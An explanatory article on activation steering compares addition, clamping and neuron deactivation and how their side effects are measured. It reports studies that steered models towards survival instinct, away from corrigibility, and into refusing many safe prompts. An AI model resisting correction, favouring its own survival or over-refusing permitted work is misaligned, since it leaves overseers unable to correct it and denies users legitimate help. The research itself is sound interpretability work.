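# Addition, clamping and neuron deactivation in activation steering: effects, side effects and fair comparison

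## What activation steering changes inside a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate results it computes while it runs. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that define it. Prompting changes the text the model receives. Steering leaves both the weights and the text unchanged, so the original model returns once the editing stops, which makes steering easy to try and undo. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's possible behaviour to a landscape in which fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

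In an early case from 2017, researchers controlled the sentiment of generated text by holding the "Sentiment Neuron", a single unit in the network, at a fixed value. Most later methods add something to the activations instead. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of controlling a model, lists both adding a fixed vector and clamping the activations to a certain value along a fixed direction. Other researchers switch units off.

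Addition, clamping and neuron deactivation can target the same concept but affect the text differently. Addition changes the activations at every token by the same amount, whatever the model has already computed there, while clamping and deactivation change them by an amount that depends on their existing values. Most of the differences in the damage these edits cause stem from this.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

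Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

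Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens; the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use, with h for a token's vector, one layer does this:

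h after attention = h + Attention(h)

h after the MLP = h after attention + MLP(h after attention)

The residual stream is the model's running vector. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading and writing its value. Anything added to the stream at layer 12, for example, stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Every later layer takes the altered vector as input, and attention carries the alteration to later tokens. One small edit can therefore change a whole answer, including parts that nobody meant to change.

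### Neurons and directions

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. For each token, it computes a single number, its activation, and the MLP adds that number times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. On this view, a model already steers itself thousands of times per layer, and a researcher who steers it is doing the same kind of thing.

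Adding or subtracting a single neuron's output vector can change what a language model says it is. The website *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons by adding a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream in one run, subtracting it in another, and asking "Who are you?" each time. Unedited, the model gives its name and maker. When the output vector of neuron 271 in layer 7 was added, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." Only about 4 per cent of the 884,736 replies described someone or something other than an AI. The edits were also very large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream vector, with weaker retries where the reply was incoherent.

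A direction is any vector of length one in the same space as the residual stream, and it need not match any neuron's output vector. Researchers often use a direction to represent a concept. They commonly compute it by running the model on texts with and without the concept, averaging the activations in each group, subtracting one average from the other, and scaling the difference to length one.

The projection p measures how far an activation h extends along a direction v. It is the dot product h · v, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. With two entries instead of thousands, h = (2, 6) and v = (0.6, 0.8) give p = 1.2 + 4.8 = 6. A high projection suggests that the concept is present, and Wu and colleagues use the dot product to detect concepts.

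Researchers disagree about how literally to take the link between directions and concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also built two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised these vectors for the purpose, so they prove that such directions exist but not how common they are among the directions people ordinarily use. Hewitt sees no reason to call the ordinary ones more natural. Even so, the result suggests that adding a vector more strongly may produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one.

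### Sparse autoencoders

For some years, many researchers thought neurons were a poor choice of unit to edit, even though they are the obvious one. Anthropic (2023) judged that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. A single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions.

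A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained model meant to untangle them. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and the number at that position is the feature's activation. The decoder has a fixed vector for each feature. It multiplies each vector by the feature's activation and adds the results, plus a constant, to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training favours a close reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. These aims conflict, so the reconstruction is never perfect. The difference, e = h − ĥ, is called the reconstruction error.

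To edit a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen first compute the error e, then set the feature to its new value, decode, and add e back. If the feature's activation changes from p to p′ and its decoder vector is v, the decoder's output changes by (p′ − p)v, so the model receives exactly h + (p′ − p)v. Without e, the model would also lose whatever the SAE fails to capture, and a reader could mistake that loss for an effect of the edit.

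The case against neurons has weakened lately. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. Researchers use both neurons and SAE features, and the arithmetic of an edit is the same for both, so "unit" here means either one.

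### The three edits in one notation

Let p be the value before the edit, either a unit's activation or the projection onto a direction, and let p′ be the value after the edit.

- Addition: p′ = p + s, where s is a fixed amount.
- Clamping: p′ = c, where c is a fixed value.
- Deactivation: p′ = 0.

The push is what the edit does to the residual stream:

push = (p′ − p) × v

Here v is the direction or, for a unit, its output vector. A neuron's output vector need not have length one, so the same change in activation can produce a larger shift for one neuron than for another. When an edit changes several units in a layer, the total shift is the sum of their individual shifts.

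Deactivation is arithmetically the same as clamping with c = 0. It has its own name because people use it for a different purpose, to remove something, and often apply it to many units at once. Caps and floors are one-sided versions of clamping that change only values above the cap or below the floor.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a unit responds to baseball, and its values in one sentence are 0 on the token "the", 4 on "team" and 9 on "pitcher". The table shows the new value for each token, with the size of the change in brackets.

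| Edit | "the", p = 0 | "team", p = 4 | "pitcher", p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, s = 6 | 6 (+6) | 10 (+6) | 15 (+6) |
| Clamping, c = 6 | 6 (+6) | 6 (+2) | 6 (−3) |
| Deactivation | 0 (0) | 0 (−4) | 0 (−9) |

Addition keeps the differences between the tokens, so "pitcher" is still 9 above "the", but it also raises "pitcher" to 15, well above any value the unit had in the sentence. Clamping removes these differences, so the unit no longer distinguishes the baseball word from the article. It also moves the token most about baseball away from baseball, even though the aim was to add more of it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition over clamping to avoid such sign flips. Clamping to a value higher than any the unit reaches by itself also avoids them, but requires larger pushes. Deactivation leaves "the" unchanged, and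 its push grows with the unit's activity.

In each row, the size of the push is a straight-line function of the current value, p: s for addition, c − p for clamping and −p for deactivation. Other such functions are possible. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) examined how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had edited the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics. The edit amounted to steering, because it pushed the activations along one fixed direction with a strength that depended linearly on their current values.

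### What counts as a side effect

The on-target effect of an edit is the change in behaviour it was meant to cause, such as more talk of baseball. Any other change is a side effect. Some side effects are hard to avoid because the directions for different concepts are rarely exactly at right angles. If the direction for cricket has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction for baseball, adding 6 times the baseball direction also raises the projection onto the cricket direction by 1.8.

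Duan measures this kind of spread inside the model by counting how many features at a later layer change by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Duan also counts inconsistency as a side effect, meaning that the same edit shifts the output in different ways depending on the context. It seems cleaner to treat inconsistency as a separate fault, since a method can affect its target inconsistently without harming anything else.

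Most researchers look at the model's predictions or its text instead, and they use a handful of measures.

**Perplexity.** A model's loss on ordinary text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes loss as "how far off its predictions are". Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 per cent of a model's neuron activations to zero in the parts of the network they studied, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. In a model with a loss of 2.0, that would raise perplexity from about 7.4 to 7.8.

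Some researchers instead generate text with the edited model and compute the text's perplexity with an unedited one. This method can give broken text an excellent score, because a model may start repeating tokens when steering goes badly wrong, and endless repetition is very easy to predict. Steering with one type of SAE produced such repetition in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

**Judged fluency and instruction following.** A reader would notice the repetition at once, and a second language model can stand in for the reader. In AxBench, this judge scores each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the target concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The concept score measures the on-target effect, and the other two measure side effects. Wu and colleagues combine the scores with the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score, or zero if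 any score is zero. If the target concept is baseball, gibberish gets zero however often it mentions baseball. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, whichever score is the 1. A fluent response that follows the instruction but contains only a little baseball therefore gets the same result as one full of baseball in damaged English, so the separate scores are needed to learn what an edit breaks.

**Benchmark accuracy** is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a standard test. Comparing it with and without the edit shows whether the model keeps its knowledge and reasoning. Many of these tests are multiple-choice. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models by steering, and they warn in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. This is probably because picking an option takes a single token, while a written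 answer takes hundreds in a row, so errors can build up.

Almost any disturbance will hurt a model a little, so none of these measures is enough to show whether the damage comes from the particular units chosen or from interference as such. A random control helps separate the two. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) deactivates SAE features that seem to signal ungrammatical sentences and compares the result with deactivating an equally large random set. It also runs the model with the SAE in place and no feature altered, as a baseline for both. Deactivating the chosen features should affect well-formed sentences no more than deactivating the random ones. If it affects them more, the edit has damaged the model's fluency in general, and its effect on ungrammatical sentences is weak evidence about grammar.

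## Adding a direction to the activations

Addition needs a direction, a layer, a set of tokens and a strength. The usual recipe takes the direction from contrasting texts:

1. Choose two sets of prompts that differ in the target concept, such as polite and rude replies to the same questions.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position.
3. Average the recorded vectors within each set.
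4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, d, is the steering vector.
5. Multiply d by a coefficient, α.
6. Run the model on a new prompt and add αd to the residual stream at the chosen layer and tokens.

In the notation of the previous section, the direction is v = d/‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d, and the amount added is s = α‖d‖. A coefficient of α = 2 therefore adds more when the steering vector is longer. The *Neuron Persona Library* avoids this by dividing each vector by its length and scaling it to the residual stream.

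The choice of texts in the first step matters a good deal. The second set can contain the opposite of the concept or just unrelated text. Opposites that match in everything else have an advantage, because whatever the two sets share cancels in the subtraction. Synthetic text can work better than realistic text. To edit a small Qwen model that kept repeating itself, GPT-6 Astra built a direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. ZhiW found that this worked substantially better than using the model's own answers.

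### Activation Addition and Contrastive Activation Addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, skipped the averaging and used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

d = h("Love") − h("Hate")

h ← h + c · d

Here c is the coefficient, usually between 3 and 20. The method pads the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, which gives one difference vector per position. It adds these vectors at the start of the user's prompt and adds nothing at later tokens. Even so, a steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever," where it had written an insult without steering. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank space, GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, talked about weddings in more than 90 per cent of its completions when the vector was added at the best layer,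 compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

The first version of the paper claimed that the method gave this control without harming the model's performance. A later, expanded version claims only that the method sometimes preserves performance on other tasks, and its results explain the change. On film reviews, a Llama 3 model turned negative text positive 35 per cent of the time with steering and 20 per cent without, but steering raised the perplexity of its text from 18.5 to 29.3. Prompting alone succeeded 25 per cent of the time and left perplexity unchanged. The trade-off was far worse on posts from a notoriously toxic forum, where steering lowered the toxicity score from 0.323 to 0.305 but raised perplexity from 19.3 to 48.0. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to unrelated factual questions.

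A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. With n pairs, the steering vector is

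d = (1/n) × the sum over all pairs of [h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter)]

They read h at the answer letter, the only token that differs within a pair. The letter clearly affects the activations, so the matching answer needs to be "A" about as often as "B", or the vector will partly encode the difference between the letters. At run time they add αd to h at every token after the user's prompt.

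The table gives some of their results for Llama 2 13B Chat, measured as the average probability of the answer that matches each behaviour, at three values of α.

| Behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

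Subtracting a behaviour's vector reduced all seven behaviours tested, and adding it increased all of them except sycophancy, which fell slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, but multiple-choice tests can miss damage to longer answers. Larger coefficients lowered the quality of written answers, according to both human readers and a GPT-4 judge, so the researchers limited the size of the coefficients.

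### Directions from SAEs, neurons and training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands of directions, because each feature has a decoder vector. A researcher can look for a feature with a suitable description and add its vector, without needing contrasting prompts. However, Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines steered better than SAEs.

A feature's description is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, and in each group only one feature steered the model on the test prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed related to blue based on the words they promoted, but the texts that activated one of them were not about blue in particular. The researchers multiplied each feature's activation by a negative number, which is not strictly addition, but anyone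 choosing a decoder vector to add faces the same problem.

Single neurons are another source of steering directions. In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens, a tool for interpreting output vectors. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, without any training or labelled examples. When used to detect harmful text, the same neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled data.

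A neuron normally contributes its output vector only where the context activates it, but steering by addition applies the vector everywhere. The sign of the vector also matters. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this through negative activations, which add the negative of its output vector, so promoting "John" by steering requires subtracting that vector.

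Researchers can also train a steering vector, adjusting it step by step until the model produces the desired text. Hewitt argues that trained vectors steer better than differences of averages and harm quality less. Training takes more work, and the same vector is still added regardless of what the model is doing.

### The same push at every token

Because addition doesn't depend on the current value, nothing has to be measured while the model runs. Turner and colleagues compare their vectors to "virtual bias terms", since a layer can already contain constants that it adds to every input. The drawback is that a baseball vector changes the activations by the same amount at a comma, or at a number in a tax calculation, as at the word "pitcher". The change is irrelevant at some tokens, including where the concept is out of place, and unneeded at others because the activations already represent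 the concept strongly.

According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), one of the major limitations of Contrastive Activation Addition is that the coefficient alone may not determine how the steered model behaves, because the result also depends on how much of the behaviour was present before steering. A coefficient that is just large enough for a prompt that evokes little of the behaviour may be far too large for one that already evokes a lot.

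Prompting seems to work differently. Telling a model to be polite, for example, shifts its activations by an amount that varies from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares activations with and without such an instruction and proposes steering with a separate coefficient at each token, chosen to bring the activations as close as possible to those under the prompt. Other researchers choose the coefficients so that every token ends up with the same projection onto the direction, which makes the method a form of clamping.

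The Qwen edit also suggests that it helps to use the current value when setting the strength of the push. The push already varied with the activations, and ZhiW improved it by training a second vector, the "sensing vector", to set its strength at each point while keeping the direction fixed. This was one small model and one fault, so other cases may not show the same gain.

### How the push travels through later layers

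Suppose a researcher adds a vector u to the residual stream at every token at layer 12. The part of u that remains after the final layer directly raises the scores of some next tokens and lowers others. Adding u also changes which MLP neurons fire in later layers, and those neurons add their own vectors to the residual stream. It can also affect the scores through attention.

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value for every token. For each token, the head compares the query with the keys of the tokens up to that point to produce the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values. Adding a direction to the activations could therefore change the attention pattern or the values.

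Adding a direction to the activations appears to affect the model's behaviour mainly through the attention values. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three small open models towards or away from refusing requests. When they fixed every attention pattern to what it was without steering, steering lost only 8.83 per cent of its performance.

They studied only refusal, but there is a simple reason to expect something similar for other concepts. Let V be the matrix that turns a token's vector into its value, and let wᵢ be the weight on token i. If every token receives the same push, then, leaving aside the rescaling described below,

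sum of wᵢV(hᵢ + u) = sum of wᵢVhᵢ + Vu

because the weights sum to 1. The head's output shifts by Vu wherever it looks. Much of the effect on the pattern cancels too. The same push on every key raises all of a query's matches by roughly the same amount, and only the differences between matches affect the weights. The cancellation is incomplete, since the push also changes the queries and models encode the position of each token.

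If the researcher adds the direction at only some tokens, the shift shrinks to Vu times the share of attention that falls on them. Contrastive Activation Addition leaves the user's prompt unchanged, so a head that attends mostly to the prompt shifts little. Activation Addition changes only the beginning, and attention carries the effect to later tokens. The generated text also carries it forward, because a model that has started writing about a wedding bases its next words partly on what it has already written.

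A strong push also shrinks the original content, because the model rescales the token's vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP computation. If h has length 100 and a push of the same length is at right angles to it, the sum has length 141. After rescaling, the original content is only about 71 per cent as large as it would be without the push. With a much larger push, later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the prompt was, so the model can no longer respond to the prompt.

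Researchers choose the layer at which to add a vector largely by trial and error. In GPT-2-XL, the wedding vector worked even at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6 and became less effective after that. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In their data, activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers have some freedom to add its vector at other layers, though the effect may differ.

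### How behaviour responds to strength

It is tempting to treat the coefficient as a volume control, so that doubling it gives twice as much of the concept. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen in a simplified model, where each concept is a separate set of tokens and the model has learned its training data perfectly. The probability P of a next token z then changes with the coefficient as follows:

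P(z) after steering is proportional to P(z) × e^(αM(z))

M(z) measures how strongly token z is associated with the concept. It is the average log-probability of z after texts with the concept, minus the average after texts without it. The table shows an invented example with a three-word vocabulary and a steering vector for the concept of weddings.

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
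| "the" | 0 | 90% | 35% | 1% |
| "cake" | 1 | 8% | 23% | 7% |
| "bride" | 2 | 2% | 42% | 92% |

As the push grows, the combined probability of the two wedding words rises from 10 to 65 to 99 per cent. It follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flattens near the top. The probability of "cake" alone rises and then falls, because a word gains probability only while its M is above the average for all words, weighted by their current probabilities, and that average climbs with the push. Eventually "bride" has nearly all the probability. The concept score is then very high, but the text would just repeat "bride".

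Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this rise and fall, and confirm the pattern on eleven language models. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it, so a useful range of strengths exists where the concept is already common and the vocabulary has not yet collapsed. The peak strengths depend on the context, so a coefficient that suits one prompt may be too strong for another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Stickland and colleagues that large coefficients can do as much harm as halving the model's training compute.

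Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, approached strength through the model's "belief" that a concept applies. They express this belief as log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). If the log-odds depend on the projection in a straight line, then adding a fixed amount to the projection adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. Examples in the prompt also add to the log-odds, by an amount that grows more slowly as they accumulate. With the letters slightly changed, their equation is

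log-odds = a·m + b + g·Nᵏ

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The constants a and g weight the steering and the examples, and the exponent k controls the slowdown.

The same shift in log-odds changes the probability of a behaviour most when that probability starts in the middle of the range. A shift of 2 raises a probability of 1 per cent to 7 per cent, 50 per cent to 88 per cent, and 95 per cent to just over 99 per cent.

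The equation also predicts how steering and prompting combine. With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, g = 1 and k = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples before the behaviour becomes more likely than not. Steering reduces this to 9 examples at m = 1 and 4 at m = 2. Near this threshold, a small change in steering strength can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

To test the equation, the team asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements. They gave it up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and steered towards the persona with a difference-of-averages vector. They fitted the equation's constants to the model's answers at some steering strengths, then predicted its answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

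This close fit held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, but broke down beyond those ranges. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, which can hide prompts that respond unusually.

The older Llama 2 figures fit a constant shift less well. Adding the corrigibility vector moved the average by about 1.3 in log-odds, while subtracting it moved the average by only 0.5. For refusal, subtracting the vector had the larger effect. Averaging probabilities before converting them to log-odds distorts these figures somewhat, but they are a reason not to assume that a vector works equally well in both directions.

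Hewitt's single direction steers a model for a different task at each of four strengths. This is a more basic challenge to the idea that strength works like a volume control. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. If strength only controlled intensity, larger strengths should have made the text more negative, or at worst incoherent.

This does not contradict the smooth curves found by Bigelow and colleagues, who measured only the choice between "yes" and "no" and so could not have detected a move towards a third behaviour. Even the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues allows a mild version of Hewitt's result, in which the vector switches between whole tasks as its strength increases. In the model, with different starting probabilities, "cake" could be the most likely word at medium strengths and "bride" at high ones, although both lie along the same direction.

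Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works well and that some directions may behave simply, but he objects to relying on this without checking. Someone choosing a strength therefore cannot assume that results at 2 and 8 predict what happens at 5. A side effect could appear at 5 but not at 2 or 8, and a test that scored only the target concept would miss it at any strength.

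## Clamping a unit to a fixed value or range

Clamping sets a unit to a chosen value, c, on every token, so the size of the change depends on the unit's original activation. Adding a vector instead changes the activation by a chosen amount and lets the final value vary. Because clamping overwrites the original value, the model loses whatever information that value carried.

### Overwriting one SAE feature

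Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model of the time. They edited the residual stream halfway through the model in the usual way for an SAE feature: they encoded the activation, overwrote feature i with c, decoded the edited list and added back the reconstruction error. With zᵢ for the feature's original activation and vᵢ for its decoder vector, the result is

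h ← h + (c − zᵢ)vᵢ

Clamping a feature is therefore the same as adding its decoder vector with a coefficient of c minus the feature's current value. They did this at every token, including those in the user's prompt. Adding back the error mattered because the reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained.

The same rule applies to the projection onto a direction, but there the amount added varies more from token to token than it does for an SAE feature. In SAEs with up to 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, so any particular feature is off at almost every token. Wherever it is off, clamping it to c adds exactly cvᵢ, as addition would. A projection is hardly ever exactly zero, so clamping it adds a different amount at nearly every token.

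### Why clamp values are multiples of a maximum

Feature activations have no natural unit. If one feature peaks at 2 and another at 40, clamping both to 10 sets the first to five times its maximum and the second to a quarter of its maximum. Templeton and colleagues therefore expressed the clamp value c as a multiple of the feature's largest activation in the SAE's training data, usually trying multiples between −10 and 10. The encoder sets negative values to zero, so a feature's activation is never negative on its own, but it can still be clamped to a negative value, which subtracts the decoder vector.

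Features typically had to be clamped to values outside the range seen in the data to produce interesting results. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, while clamping changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum seen in the data, the model usually broke down and might repeat a single token forever.

The convention makes features roughly comparable. The maximum comes from a single token, so a larger sample of text could raise it. The multiple needed to change behaviour also varied from feature to feature. Other researchers give clamp values in the SAE's own units, so a clamp of 10 in one paper can be much stronger or weaker than in another.

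### The change of sign and the lost variation

A clamp meant to strengthen a concept weakens it wherever the concept is already stronger than the clamp value, as in the baseball example. How often this happens depends on the clamp value. The table shows the push for three clamp values, where M is the feature's maximum.

| Clamp value | Push where the feature is off | Push at half the maximum | Push at the maximum |
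|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5M | +0.5M | 0 | −0.5M |
| M | +M | +0.5M | 0 |
| 10M | +10M | +9.5M | +9M |

A clamp of 0.5M keeps the feature within its normal range, but it pushes the feature down instead of up on the tokens most about the concept. A clamp of 10M always pushes the feature up on data like that used to find M, but the push varies by only a tenth across tokens, so the clamp behaves much like a very strong addition. Raising c to avoid downward pushes therefore removes most of what distinguishes clamping from addition.

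All three clamps erase the feature's variation from token to token, which often carries information. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to the bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other landmarks. After a clamp, it has the same value for the bridge, a landmark and a comma. Some of the information survives because the clamp doesn't change related features or the reconstruction error.

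The original value that a clamp replaces can matter a lot, as an experiment with computer code shows. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature that was active on many kinds of programming error. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. In both cases, the model's answer followed the clamped value instead of the original one, which carried evidence about whether the code had a bug.

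Templeton and colleagues also compared their features with ordinary steering vectors. They took seven cases where clamping had worked and built a difference-of-averages vector for each from a few examples. Adding the vector worked about as well as clamping in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. This is weak evidence for clamping over addition, because the cases were selected for clamping's success and the vectors came from very little data. The directions also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from clamping rather than adding.

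### Golden Gate Claude and the social-bias study

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then offered an online version of the model with this feature turned up for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, this version would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

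The edit moved the activations along one known direction, so Anthropic's description of it as precise and surgical is fair as far as the activations are concerned. Its effect on the model's answers was much broader, since most replies mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration showed that clamping could control a production model, but did not measure what else it changed.

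Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported such measurements for the same model. The team chose 29 features related to social bias and political views and steered with each at factors between −20 and 20. They measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. They measured bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

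Anthropic describes the edit as adding a constant in the feature's direction, but the earlier paper it cites for the details uses clamping. The two methods have the same effect wherever the feature is inactive. The difference matters most at a factor of 0, which the team treats as the unsteered baseline. Adding zero changes nothing, but clamping to zero switches the feature off on any token where it was active.

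Steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on MMLU scores, and this "sweet spot" was the same for all 29 features. Accuracy fell sharply outside it. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) includes sample replies that show the decline. In one example, the model was steered with a feature for awareness of gender bias and asked to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. At a factor of 5, it completed the sentence and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the nurse and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

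Even inside the sweet spot, the effects were hard to predict from a feature's description. Moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10 per cent and the age-bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The feature for immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. A feature for multiple perspectives was more useful, lowering the overall bias score by about 3 per cent at a factor of 5 without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

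Prompts caused a spread from abortion to immigration similar to the one seen with clamping. When Durmus told the model to hold various views on abortion, its anti-immigration answers ranged from 16 to 51 per cent. The model probably associates the two opinions, so changing one changes the other whatever the method. The figures are somewhat noisy because the team estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples per question. Since the tests were multiple-choice, they may have missed damage to longer answers inside the sweet spot.

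### Clamping refusal and philosophy upwards

A second 2024 study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, found much larger side effects. The researchers wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer. To find a feature for refusal, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each of these to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that increased refusals of harmful prompts the most.

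The table shows the results for two clamp values (in the SAE's units) and for a system prompt telling the model to consider safety. The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that the model answers in writing.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
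|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58% | 6% | 69% | 65% | 83% |
| System prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 67% | 84% |
| Clamp at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 60% | 70% |
| Clamp at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 54% | 36% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 improved the score on unsafe prompts by five points but lowered the mathematics score by 34. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the model was getting questions wrong rather than refusing them. Scores fell in every MMLU category, and the clamped model chose answer C far more often than any other. Replacing the activations with unedited SAE reconstructions hardly changed the scores, so the SAE itself did not cause the drop.

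The team also clamped a feature for Western philosophy to check whether the drop in benchmark scores was specific to refusal, which may be bound up with everything else the model has learned about being helpful. Scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. The model's answers to unrelated questions also mentioned philosophy, and one named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

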